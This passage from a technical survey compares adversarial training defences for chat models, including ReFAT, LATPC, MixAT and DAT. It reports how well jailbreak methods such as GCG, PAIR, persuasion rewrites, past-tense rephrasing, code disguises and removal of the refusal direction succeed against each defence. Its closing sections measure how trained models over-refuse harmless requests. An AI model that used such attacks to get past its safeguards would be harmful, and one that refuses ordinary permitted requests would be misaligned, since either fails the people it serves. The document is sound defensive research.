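Yu and colleagues offer two reasons to think that this imitates real jailbreaks. Successful attacks with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written prompts all moved the activations roughly along $-r$. When they reset the component along $r$ to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks mostly stopped working. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, though, so resetting the component could also stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

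Yu and colleagues also argue that removing $r$ approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared it with 99 random perturbations of the same length and found that, for the last few layers, removing $r$ was among the most damaging. This is a weak test because 99 random tries would almost certainly miss the worst direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is about $1/64$. A comparison with PGD, which follows the gradient, would have been more informative.

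The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with success rates in percent. In the fourth column, the attacker removes the refusal direction from the model's activations and enters the harmful request unchanged. The last column counts forward and backward passes per training update.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 2 |
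| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 2,572 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 22 |
| Targeted LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 2.5 |

Refusal training and ReFAT used the same data, so the difference between their results isolates the effect of subtracting $r$. Subtracting $r$ more than halved the success rates of both GCG and PAIR. On Mistral-7B, it reduced GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 16.6%. Refusal training helped much less here than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, possibly because it only made refusals more likely and had no loss term to make harmful answers less likely.

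GCG attacks succeeded least often against LAT, and PAIR attacks least often against ReFAT, but only ReFAT gave strong protection against removal of the refusal direction, which is the change it trains on. The robustness of image classifiers similarly depends on the type of perturbation used in training. LAT searches for perturbations in all directions, yet removing the refusal direction still worked against it 45.0% of the time. The removal may exceed LAT's perturbation radius, and it acts at every layer, whereas LAT's training perturbs only four.

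The way ReFAT calculates $r$ also left gaps. Some GCG prompts still worked by getting the model to answer in Italian or informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating $r$ from instructions in more languages and styles.

### Does ReFAT make a model smoother?

ReFAT is better described as training invariance to one particular shift than as training smoothness. It trains the model to give the same answer at $h(x)$ and $h(x)-r$, but does not constrain the response to other directions, so the local Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst direction, need not fall. It also does not constrain the points between the two, where the answer could in principle change and change back.

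The training may even require the model to become more sensitive. By the definition of $r$, subtracting it moves the average harmful prompt onto the average harmless prompt, at least at the first layer where it is subtracted. The model must still refuse the shifted harmful prompts while answering the harmless ones nearby, so it has to rely on the smaller differences that remain. To separate two groups this close together, its output has to change quickly between them.

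Yi and colleagues' plots of activations are consistent with this. After training with the refusal direction removed, harmless requests that sounded harmful had moved away from ordinary harmless requests, towards a region between the harmless and harmful groups. If ReFAT made the model smoother everywhere, it would be hard to separate such requests from harmful ones. But nobody has measured the gradients of a ReFAT model, so the argument that it becomes more sensitive is untested.

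### The refusal direction after latent training

ReFAT trains explicitly against removal of the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that ordinary LAT mostly concentrates refusal in a few directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over many, which might have given the same protection as ReFAT because removing one direction would do little harm.

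The study compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, it calculated the difference in activations at layer 14, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. The table also shows what share of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after its own refusal direction was removed.

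| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

After latent adversarial training (LAT), two components explained about 75% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which makes the model easier to attack with its own refusal direction. The LAT model's direction was also the most effective against all three models, but the LAT model resisted directions from the other models slightly better.

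The results support only part of this explanation. The 95% confidence intervals for the original model (16.9% to 23.9%) and the LAT model (13.7% to 20.1%) overlap, so latent training may not have made the model any easier to attack. Most of the added concentration is in the second component, which rose from 5% to 20% of the variance. If that component also carried refusal, we would expect it to help the model refuse after the attacker removed a single direction, but it evidently didn't help much. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so some of the variance may reflect topic or style instead of refusal.

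Embedding training had a clearer advantage, leaving the model refusing about twice as often as either of the others. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3, where removing the refusal direction succeeded 36.5% of the time after CAT and 45.0% after LAT. In both experiments, which used different models and different forms of LAT, perturbing deeper layers did not give the best protection against an attack on deeper layers.

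### Removing only part of the direction

Yi and colleagues suspected that ReFAT removes too much. Their method, LATPC, keeps only those coordinates of $r$ in which the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is most consistent from pair to pair. If $M$ is a list with a 1 for each coordinate kept and a 0 for each of the others, training uses

$$h(x)-\lambda\,M\odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Robustness was best when they kept roughly 80% of the coordinates, so the method removes most of the direction after all.

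LATPC also changes the model's activations during use, in a step called calibration, to prevent unnecessary refusals. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates whether a prompt is a harmless request that only sounds harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, LATPC shifts the activations towards those of ordinary harmless requests, just far enough to bring the estimate down to the threshold.

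On HarmBench requests, the adaptive attack succeeded 13.8% of the time against the Llama-3 version of LATPC and 88.1% against ReFAT. Most of this difference came from LATPC's calibration step, without which the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time. On Mistral-7B, calibration instead raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. It is not clear why moving prompts towards harmless ones should block attacks on one model and help them on another.

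The low success rate on Llama-3 also did not carry over to the requests in AdvBench, where the adaptive attack succeeded 63% of the time against the same trained model, close to the 65% for ReFAT. The LATPC results are therefore weak evidence that perturbing activations more selectively during training makes a model more robust.

### Searching for many directions at once

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, see a different weakness in ReFAT and targeted LAT. Both produce one perturbation at a time, which usually makes the model simply comply, whereas real jailbreaks also produce harmful role-plays, code and answers in other languages. Their method therefore looks for 64 perturbations with strong but different effects, without specifying any harmful answer.

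Each training round starts with 64 random unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$. For each $v_k$, the method adds $\lambda v_k$ to every token's activations at layer 10 and records the average shift $c_k$ this causes at layer 20 over eight harmful prompts. It then adjusts the vectors for ten steps to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$.

The nuclear norm increases with both the length of the shifts and the variety of their directions. Two identical shifts of length 1 give singular values of $\sqrt2$ and 0, which sum to 1.41. Two shifts of length 1 at right angles give 1 and 1, which sum to 2. Doubling the length of the shifts doubles the sum in either case.

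This search is closely related to the local Lipschitz constant. For a fixed $\lambda$, a large shift at layer 20 means that the layers in between respond strongly to a small change at layer 10, so the method finds directions in which those layers are highly sensitive. It then trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its original answers to harmless ones under all 64 perturbations, but it doesn't penalise the sensitivity itself. Training both kinds of answer to stay constant is closer to label invariance in image classifiers than ReFAT is, because ReFAT perturbs only harmful prompts.

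In a sample run, random directions produced harmful answers 17% of the time, and a few steps of the search raised this to around 70%. Individual directions led to recognisable kinds of answer, such as role-play or code. Because the search adjusts all 64 directions together, each direction takes about 0.3 passes through the model, compared with 20 for a ten-step targeted attack. However, the search needs about 64 times as much memory for activations.

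Chen and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100 instead of counting successes. The table shows average scores for TAP and for CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as coding tasks.

| Model and attack | No training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
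| Llama-3-8B, TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B, TAP | 65.5 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B, CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 8.9 |

The largest gains were against CodeChameleon, which the older methods hardly affected. This supports the idea that varied perturbations protect against attacks that a single one misses. But against an attack that puts example answers in the prompt, the target-free method did worse than targeted LAT on Llama-3, scoring 7.5 compared with 6.8.

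To test whether variety caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with no perturbation, one targeted direction, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, or all 512. The 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both worked better than one. But the experiment did not include 64 similar directions, so it can't fully separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using more than one direction.

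The perturbation strength $\lambda$ was 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models. On Qwen, weaker perturbations produced few harmful answers to train on, while stronger ones slightly reduced robustness and caused more unnecessary refusals. A latent radius that suits one model can be ten times too large or too small for another, whereas image researchers can use 8/255 for every classifier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector moves the activations only in straight lines. Real jailbreaks may move them along curved paths that no fixed set of directions covers.

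## Attacks outside the perturbations used in training

Adversarial training improves a model's behaviour near its training prompts, but people can request the same harmful content in very different words. A change of tense, a translation or a persuasive story can replace most of a prompt's tokens and alter its length. CAT's usual perturbation ball is far too small to contain such a prompt. A model can therefore resist reworded prompts only if its training generalises beyond the ball or includes such prompts. The distribution gap is the difference between the harmful prompts used in training and the range of prompts that people could write.

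### Requests in another tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any worked. They also tested the future tense. The table shows success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4, for four of the eight models in the main test.

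| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

R2D2, the only one of the eight models adversarially trained against GCG suffixes, did worst against past-tense rewrites. The experiment did not include Zephyr-7B, the model R2D2 was made from, so we can't tell whether the adversarial training helped. The result also depends on the judge. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the rewrites succeeded against R2D2 56% of the time.

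R2D2's weakness seems to extend beyond the past tense. Future-tense rewrites worked almost as well according to GPT-4, and better according to the other two judges. Repeated attempts probably also explain some of the increase. Twenty independent attempts with an 18% chance each would succeed at least once 98% of the time, and R2D2 already answered 23% of the direct requests. For GPT-4o the wording clearly mattered, because a single past-tense rewrite succeeded 57% of the time.

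Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, though the model also refused more harmless requests. This training involved no perturbations, so the original failure was at least partly due to a gap in the data.

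### Perturbing embeddings around rephrased prompts

*MixAT* combines reworded prompts with embedding perturbations. The rewording comes from PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), an attack that rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of a harmful request $x$, the training attack can use any point in

$$\mathcal N(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\;\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

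By default, training perturbs the embeddings of rephrased prompts in half the batches and those of the original requests in the other half. The loss is the same as in CAT. Each rephrasing has its own perturbation ball, so training covers many small regions that may be far apart.

The MixAT paper reports success rates for direct requests and six attacks: PAP, TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and jailbreaks written by people. It also reports an "at least one" rate, the share of requests for which any of these seven tests obtained a harmful answer. This rate can be much higher than the rate for any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different requests. For one CAT model, the highest rate for any single test was 42.5%, but the "at least one" rate was 70%.

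The table gives "at least one" rates in percent for 40 HarmBench requests. Text-only training uses the PAP rephrasings without perturbing their embeddings.

| Model | No defence | CAT | Text only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5–70 | 77.5 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 95 | 100 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 82.5 | 70 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 15 |
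| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 |

The range for CAT on Zephyr covers a retrained model and a released one. For MixAT on Zephyr, the paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15%, a difference of one request. Random variation between attack runs is larger. Three runs against the released CAT model gave 70%, 40% and 55%, while three against MixAT gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. A larger test with 240 requests, which left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, gave 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. MixAT's advantage is therefore much larger than the noise.

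The success rates of individual attacks on Llama-3-8B show why neither component is enough on its own. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. Text-only training reduced PAP's success rate from 45% to 2.5%, but GCG's rose from 47.5% to 52.5%. With MixAT, PAP never succeeded, PAIR succeeded 2.5% of the time and GCG 22.5%. Adding some GCG prompts to MixAT's training lowered GCG's rate to 2.5% and the "at least one" rate to 15%, but training took almost eight times as long.

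### Where the perturbations need to be

Some of the MixAT experiments isolate the effect of the embedding perturbations. One compares two Zephyr models. Every harmful training prompt was rephrased for both models, but only one model was trained with perturbed embeddings. The perturbations reduced the "at least one" rate from 77.5% to 12.5% and GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%. Both models answered about 94% of harmless requests in a test set, so a general increase in refusals cannot explain the difference.

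DualAT, an alternative to MixAT, perturbs the original requests and also trains on rephrasings, but leaves the rephrasings unperturbed. With rephrasings in 30% of the batches, its "at least one" rate on Zephyr was 65%, compared with 10% for MixAT. With rephrasings in half the batches, the rates were 22.5% for DualAT and 15% for MixAT. When rephrasings are scarce, robustness around the original requests evidently does not extend to the rephrased ones, and the model needs perturbations around both.

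The perturbations also have to be recalculated as the model changes during training. When the developers generated all the training attacks once, against the original model, the "at least one" rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. By contrast, training Qwen3.6-27B on text attacks found for a different model made it much more resistant to prompt injection. Text attacks often work on several models, whereas an embedding perturbation may work only on the weights used to calculate it.

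### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues describe the distribution gap in terms of average losses. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the harmful prompts that people could write, and $\mathcal R_{\text{train}}$ the same average over the training prompts. Let $\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{train}}$ be the average loss that the training attack actually finds. Then

$$\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{train}}=(\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{train}})+(\mathcal R_{\text{train}}-\hat{\mathcal R}_{\text{train}}).$$

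The first difference on the right comes from training prompts that don't represent the full range of prompts. The second comes from an attack that misses the worst point near a training prompt. A stronger attack reduces only the second. If every training prompt is in the present tense, even a perfect search around each one may reveal nothing about how the model responds to prompts in the past tense.

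Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which addresses both errors. It needs a varied supply of prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at answering prompts but not at generating prompts that fit a given answer. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the gaps in any order, so it can keep an answer fixed and fill in the prompt before it, which is called inpainting.

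If $q$ is the distribution of real text, the prompts $x$ for an answer $y$ follow

$$q(x\mid y)\propto q(x)\,q(y\mid x).$$

Sampling from this distribution favours prompts that are both natural and likely to lead to the answer. GCG's gibberish suffixes can make the answer likely on one model, but they are very unlikely as text. In tests on five other models, prompts from the diffusion model transferred much better than GCG's.

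The training procedure has four steps:

1. For each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, generates 1,000 prompts for a fixed harmful answer.
2. The model under training answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answers for harmfulness.
3. The developer keeps the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all.
4. CAT perturbs the embeddings of these prompts and trains the model to refuse, while a separate loss keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

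### The theorem and its fidelity assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that training on samples from a diffusion model approximates training on real prompts if the diffusion model is accurate enough. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The fidelity assumption is that, averaged over harmful answers, the distance between the real prompts and the diffusion model's prompts is at most some number $\eta$. If the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

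$$|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta,$$

where $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts. The proof takes one harmful answer at a time. The averages of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ under two distributions can differ by at most $2M$ times the distance between them. Averaging over answers gives the theorem.

With $M=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two average losses differ by at most 0.2. But if half of all real harmful prompts are in languages or formats that the diffusion model never produces, $\eta$ is at least 0.5 and the losses could differ by 1, half the possible range. Hu and colleagues do not estimate $\eta$.

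The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. The training loss uses logarithms of probabilities, which can be very large, so $M$ may be large. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would limit $M$, but they removed CAT's cutoffs because doing so improved robustness. The theorem also covers all of the diffusion model's prompts, whereas training uses only the most effective 16 in 1,000.

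At equal willingness to answer harmless requests, inpainting attacks succeeded 22% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and 61% after training on the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave a success rate of 54%, lower than training on 16 ineffective ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that training needs prompts from the natural distribution of attacks. A simpler explanation is that the model already refused the ineffective prompts, so training on them had little effect.

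They also present the improvement from 54% with one prompt to 22% with sixteen as evidence for the theorem. More samples represent the diffusion model's distribution better, but they don't make the model itself more accurate, so $\eta$ stays the same. The experiment therefore supports using varied prompts in practice but doesn't test the fidelity assumption.

### Best-of-N and inpainting

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Two of the attacks especially clearly distinguish the effects of perturbing embeddings from those of sampling prompts. Best-of-N makes 1,000 versions of a request with random changes, such as changed capitalization and scrambled words. Inpainting uses natural-looking prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3-8B, and the last column gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attack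 worked.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Sampled prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but barely affected inpainting. Training on sampled prompts without perturbing them stopped most inpainting attacks but few Best-of-N attacks. DAT, which combines the two methods, kept most of the protection against both attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, inpainting succeeded 92% of the time after CAT and 14% after DAT, and at least one attack succeeded 93% and 18% of the time, respectively.

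This pattern is consistent with smoothness partly explaining robustness. If perturbing embeddings during training makes refusals stable around each training prompt, the model should withstand random distortions of a familiar request, as CAT does. That stability does not determine how the model responds to a different prompt, which would explain why inpainting still works. Training on sampled prompts teaches the model to refuse a wider range of prompts, but without perturbations those refusals are easily disrupted.

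The experiment doesn't prove that smoothness causes the resistance to Best-of-N. Embedding attacks might instead help by providing harder training examples, as they might in CAT generally. Comparing the gradients of the CAT model with those of the model trained only on sampled prompts would help decide between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

The test also favours DAT, because its training prompts and the inpainting attack come from the same sampling method, applied to different requests. Against PAIR, which DAT's training did not include, DAT improved on CAT only from 13% to 8%. The choice of attacks also matters greatly for MixAT. The version that also trains on GCG prompts had an "at least one" rate of 15% on Llama-3-8B in its developers' tests, but 77% in this test, entirely because of inpainting.

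### Translations and code

Hu and colleagues give past-tense rewrites and translations as examples of the distribution gap, but test neither. Chen and colleagues later tested DAT on translated requests and on requests that CodeChameleon disguised as coding tasks. The table gives their average harmfulness scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and attack | No training | Targeted LAT | DAT | Target-free |
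|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 15.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, translation | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 22.3 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B, translation | 34.5 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 8.9 |

Targeted LAT and DAT both more than halved the scores for translations but hardly changed those for code. One possible reason is that a translation keeps the meaning of a request, so the model may represent it internally much like the original, whereas a coding disguise hides the meaning until the model decodes it. DAT's sampled prompts gave it only a small advantage over LAT on either attack. The diffusion model may rarely produce code disguises, which would violate the fidelity assumption.

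Training on reworded text can also leave gaps, as Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *CHASE*. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it any jailbreak templates. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the successful rewrites, without perturbing any embeddings. This reduced harmfulness by 43.2% on average across five kinds of attack and two sets of requests. Training on prompts from PAIR instead reduced it by 28.6%, with most of the benefit against PAIR itself. Since only the source of the attacks differed, this is good evidence that the choice of training prompts affects how well robustness carries over to other attacks.

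Translation was the exception. When JailbreakBench requests were translated into languages with little training data, the average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. On another set of requests, the score fell slightly. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that the training slightly weakened safety across languages.

### An unlimited radius

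Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius to infinity for both DAT and their version of CAT, to avoid tuning it. In the code this is a radius of 10 million, far larger than any attack reaches, so only the number of attack steps limits the perturbation. They used 20 steps for both methods on Llama-3-8B and for CAT on Qwen2.5-14B, and 40 for DAT on Qwen2.5-14B.

Each step has a size of 0.1, so if the attack moves every embedding entry by the full step, as in the original CAT, 20 steps can change each entry by up to 2. Typical embedding entries are around 0.02, so the attack could in principle turn any token into any other. The permitted region would then contain every prompt with the same number of tokens, including harmless ones. A model that refused throughout this region would be useless, and the part of the loss that preserves ordinary answers discourages such refusals.

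In Fu and Wang's toy model, training with an unlimited radius makes the model ignore its input. Real models trained this way still answer questions, because they train only on the points that a short gradient search reaches. Inpainting's 88% success rate against CAT shows that the search covers little of the region, since it could have reached many of the successful prompts.

DAT is therefore better described as training against a particular search procedure than as enforcing smoothness within a region. It may still produce some smoothness, because an attack with small steps raises the loss by roughly the step size times the sum of the gradient sizes along its path, so training against it favours small gradients there. But a step of 0.1 is five times the size of a typical entry, too large for this approximation to be reliable. A model could also learn to mislead a 20-step search (gradient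 masking), as image classifiers do after training against one- or two-step attacks. PAIR and Best-of-N use no gradients, and their low success rates suggest that masking is not the main reason for the robustness.

The number of steps partly replaces the radius, and Hu and colleagues vary it to trade robustness against usefulness. They did not compare limited and unlimited radii with everything else held constant. That comparison, with gradients measured at several distances from the prompt, would show whether the small radius in the original CAT contributes anything that a small number of steps does not.

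### Robustness to other perturbations in images

Slightly rotating a photograph is roughly equivalent to rewording a prompt. The rotation can change almost every pixel value without changing what the photograph shows, so the result may lie far outside the usual perturbation radius. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against 32 attacks of five types. Training against one type did not always make a classifier more robust to another and sometimes made it less robust, particularly when the training used elastic deformations, which stretch and bend the image.

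*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that a conflict between resisting small noise and resisting image shifts is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. One input value predicts the label strongly, and many others predict it weakly. A classifier that relies on the strong value resists small noise, but shifting the image can hide that value among the weak ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong value to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions resists the shifts, but it has to rely on weak values that noise can easily overwhelm.

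Language models trained against only one kind of attack also remain vulnerable to others. CAT left Llama-3-8B vulnerable to PAIR, and text-only training left it vulnerable to GCG. But combining the two kinds of training usually caused less of a trade-off between robustness to different attacks than the image theorem might suggest. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG succeeded 5% of the time after either CAT or MixAT, which combines the two, while PAIR's success rate fell from 72.5% after CAT to 7.5% after MixAT. On Llama-3-8B, however, GCG succeeded more often after MixAT than after CAT.

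Combining defences may be easier for a chat model because refusal is the correct response to a harmful request however an attacker disguises it, whereas an image classifier must choose the right class among many. Conflict between the defences could still appear as refusals of harmless requests that resemble the disguised ones.

### Larger models and deployed systems

The adversarially trained models in these experiments have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. MixAT's "at least one" rate was lower on Qwen2.5-32B than on Qwen2.5-14B, but only by three requests out of 40. Two sizes are too few to show whether larger models benefit more. Frontier systems usually combine several safeguards, so the effect of any single training method is hard to isolate.

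*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers one such safeguard for Google's models, small classifiers called probes that take a model's internal activations as input. It calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could bypass most existing guardrails. The tests of MixAT and DAT include attacks that adapt to a model's replies or gradients, but none designed specifically to exploit how these methods train models.

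## Usefulness and the refusal of harmless requests

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, at least with current methods. It makes chat models less useful mainly by causing them to refuse more harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that a model answers can fall by half, while scores on knowledge tests usually fall by a few points at most.

### Wanted and unwanted invariance

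"How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary question about computers, but changing one word gives "How do I kill a person?", which needs a very different response. "What command stops a program that has frozen?" shares hardly any words with the first question but needs much the same answer.

In embedding space, two prompts that need different responses can be closer together than two that need the same response. Swapping one token for an unrelated one moves the prompt by about 1.4 embedding lengths, while a paraphrase that replaces ten tokens moves it by about $1.4\sqrt{10}\approx4.4$. A model whose response stayed constant over a distance of 1.4 would treat the two questions about killing alike. A response that stayed constant only over a shorter distance would not guarantee the right answer to the paraphrase.

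Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the same problem in images. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. They proved that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a classifier that copied the label of the nearest known example would then label every input correctly. Similarly, a distance that put every harmless paraphrase closer than every harmful variant would already separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

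Tramèr and colleagues also showed that too much invariance can be harmful. One network for handwritten digits had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, its prediction was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made changes within this limit that turned one digit into another. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm. On images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already argued that classifiers are vulnerable when they are insensitive to meaningful changes, as well as when they are too sensitive to meaningless ones.

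The limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on complex photographs, but only once researchers can train networks that are robust to much larger changes.

The conflict has already appeared in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa with two attacks. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes even though the meaning stays the same. An antonym attack swaps one word for its opposite and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. For example, BERT still classed two questions as duplicates after one was changed to ask about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems instead of the difference. The table gives results in percent on the MNLI implication task. SAFER is a training method that randomly replaces words with synonyms.

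| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER made both models more robust to synonyms but more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. Balanced training, which Chen and colleagues propose, moves a sentence's internal representation closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. It greatly reduced the antonym attack's success but gave up much of the protection against synonyms. A model can, however, become more robust to synonyms without missing many more reversals. A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training, cut the synonym attack's success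 to about 20% on both models and changed the antonym attack's success by only about one point. Some antonym swaps leave the correct label unchanged, so the antonym attack's success rate would not be zero even for a perfect model.

Over-refusal in chat models resembles a missed antonym, because the model responds to a harmless request as if it were the harmful one nearby. CAT's loss never requires the model to treat "process" like "person", because the usual perturbation ball around a typical token contains no other token. Refusals of harmless requests, like CAT's protection against text attacks, must therefore come from refusal spreading beyond the ball.

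### Knowledge scores and compliance

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal. The *MixAT* paper reports the share of these requests that each model did not refuse, and its MMLU score. Each cell below gives the percentages for the untrained model, CAT and MixAT, in that order.

| Model | MMLU | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 56.2 / 54.5 / 55.8 | 98.8 / 50.0 / 74.0 |
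| Mistral-7B | 52.5 / 52.8 / 52.8 | 99.2 / 68.8 / 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8 / 58.0 / 59.1 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 / 61.5 / 63.4 | 94.4 / 73.2 / 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7 / 76.5 / 75.6 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1 / 79.7 / 80.7 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 |

MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points, while XSTest compliance fell by 21 to 59 points. The models mostly refused requests that resemble harmful ones. After CAT, Qwen2.5-32B still answered 92.5% of the 40 simple requests in a test called Harmless, such as how to bake a cake or change a tyre, but only 42.0% of those in XSTest.

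Compliance also varies widely with the random seed. The MixAT developers trained Zephyr three times with different seeds. All three versions had the same "at least one" attack success rate of 12.5%, but their XSTest compliance was 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Equally robust models can therefore differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests, and a difference of 20 points between two methods on one model may be due to chance. The fall across all six models, however, is too consistent to be chance.

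Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with distributional adversarial training (DAT). On Llama-3-8B, XSTest compliance fell from 0.660 to 0.464 after either CAT or DAT, while MMLU stayed at about 0.64. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered compliance from 0.748 to 0.464 and MMLU from 0.789 to 0.773.

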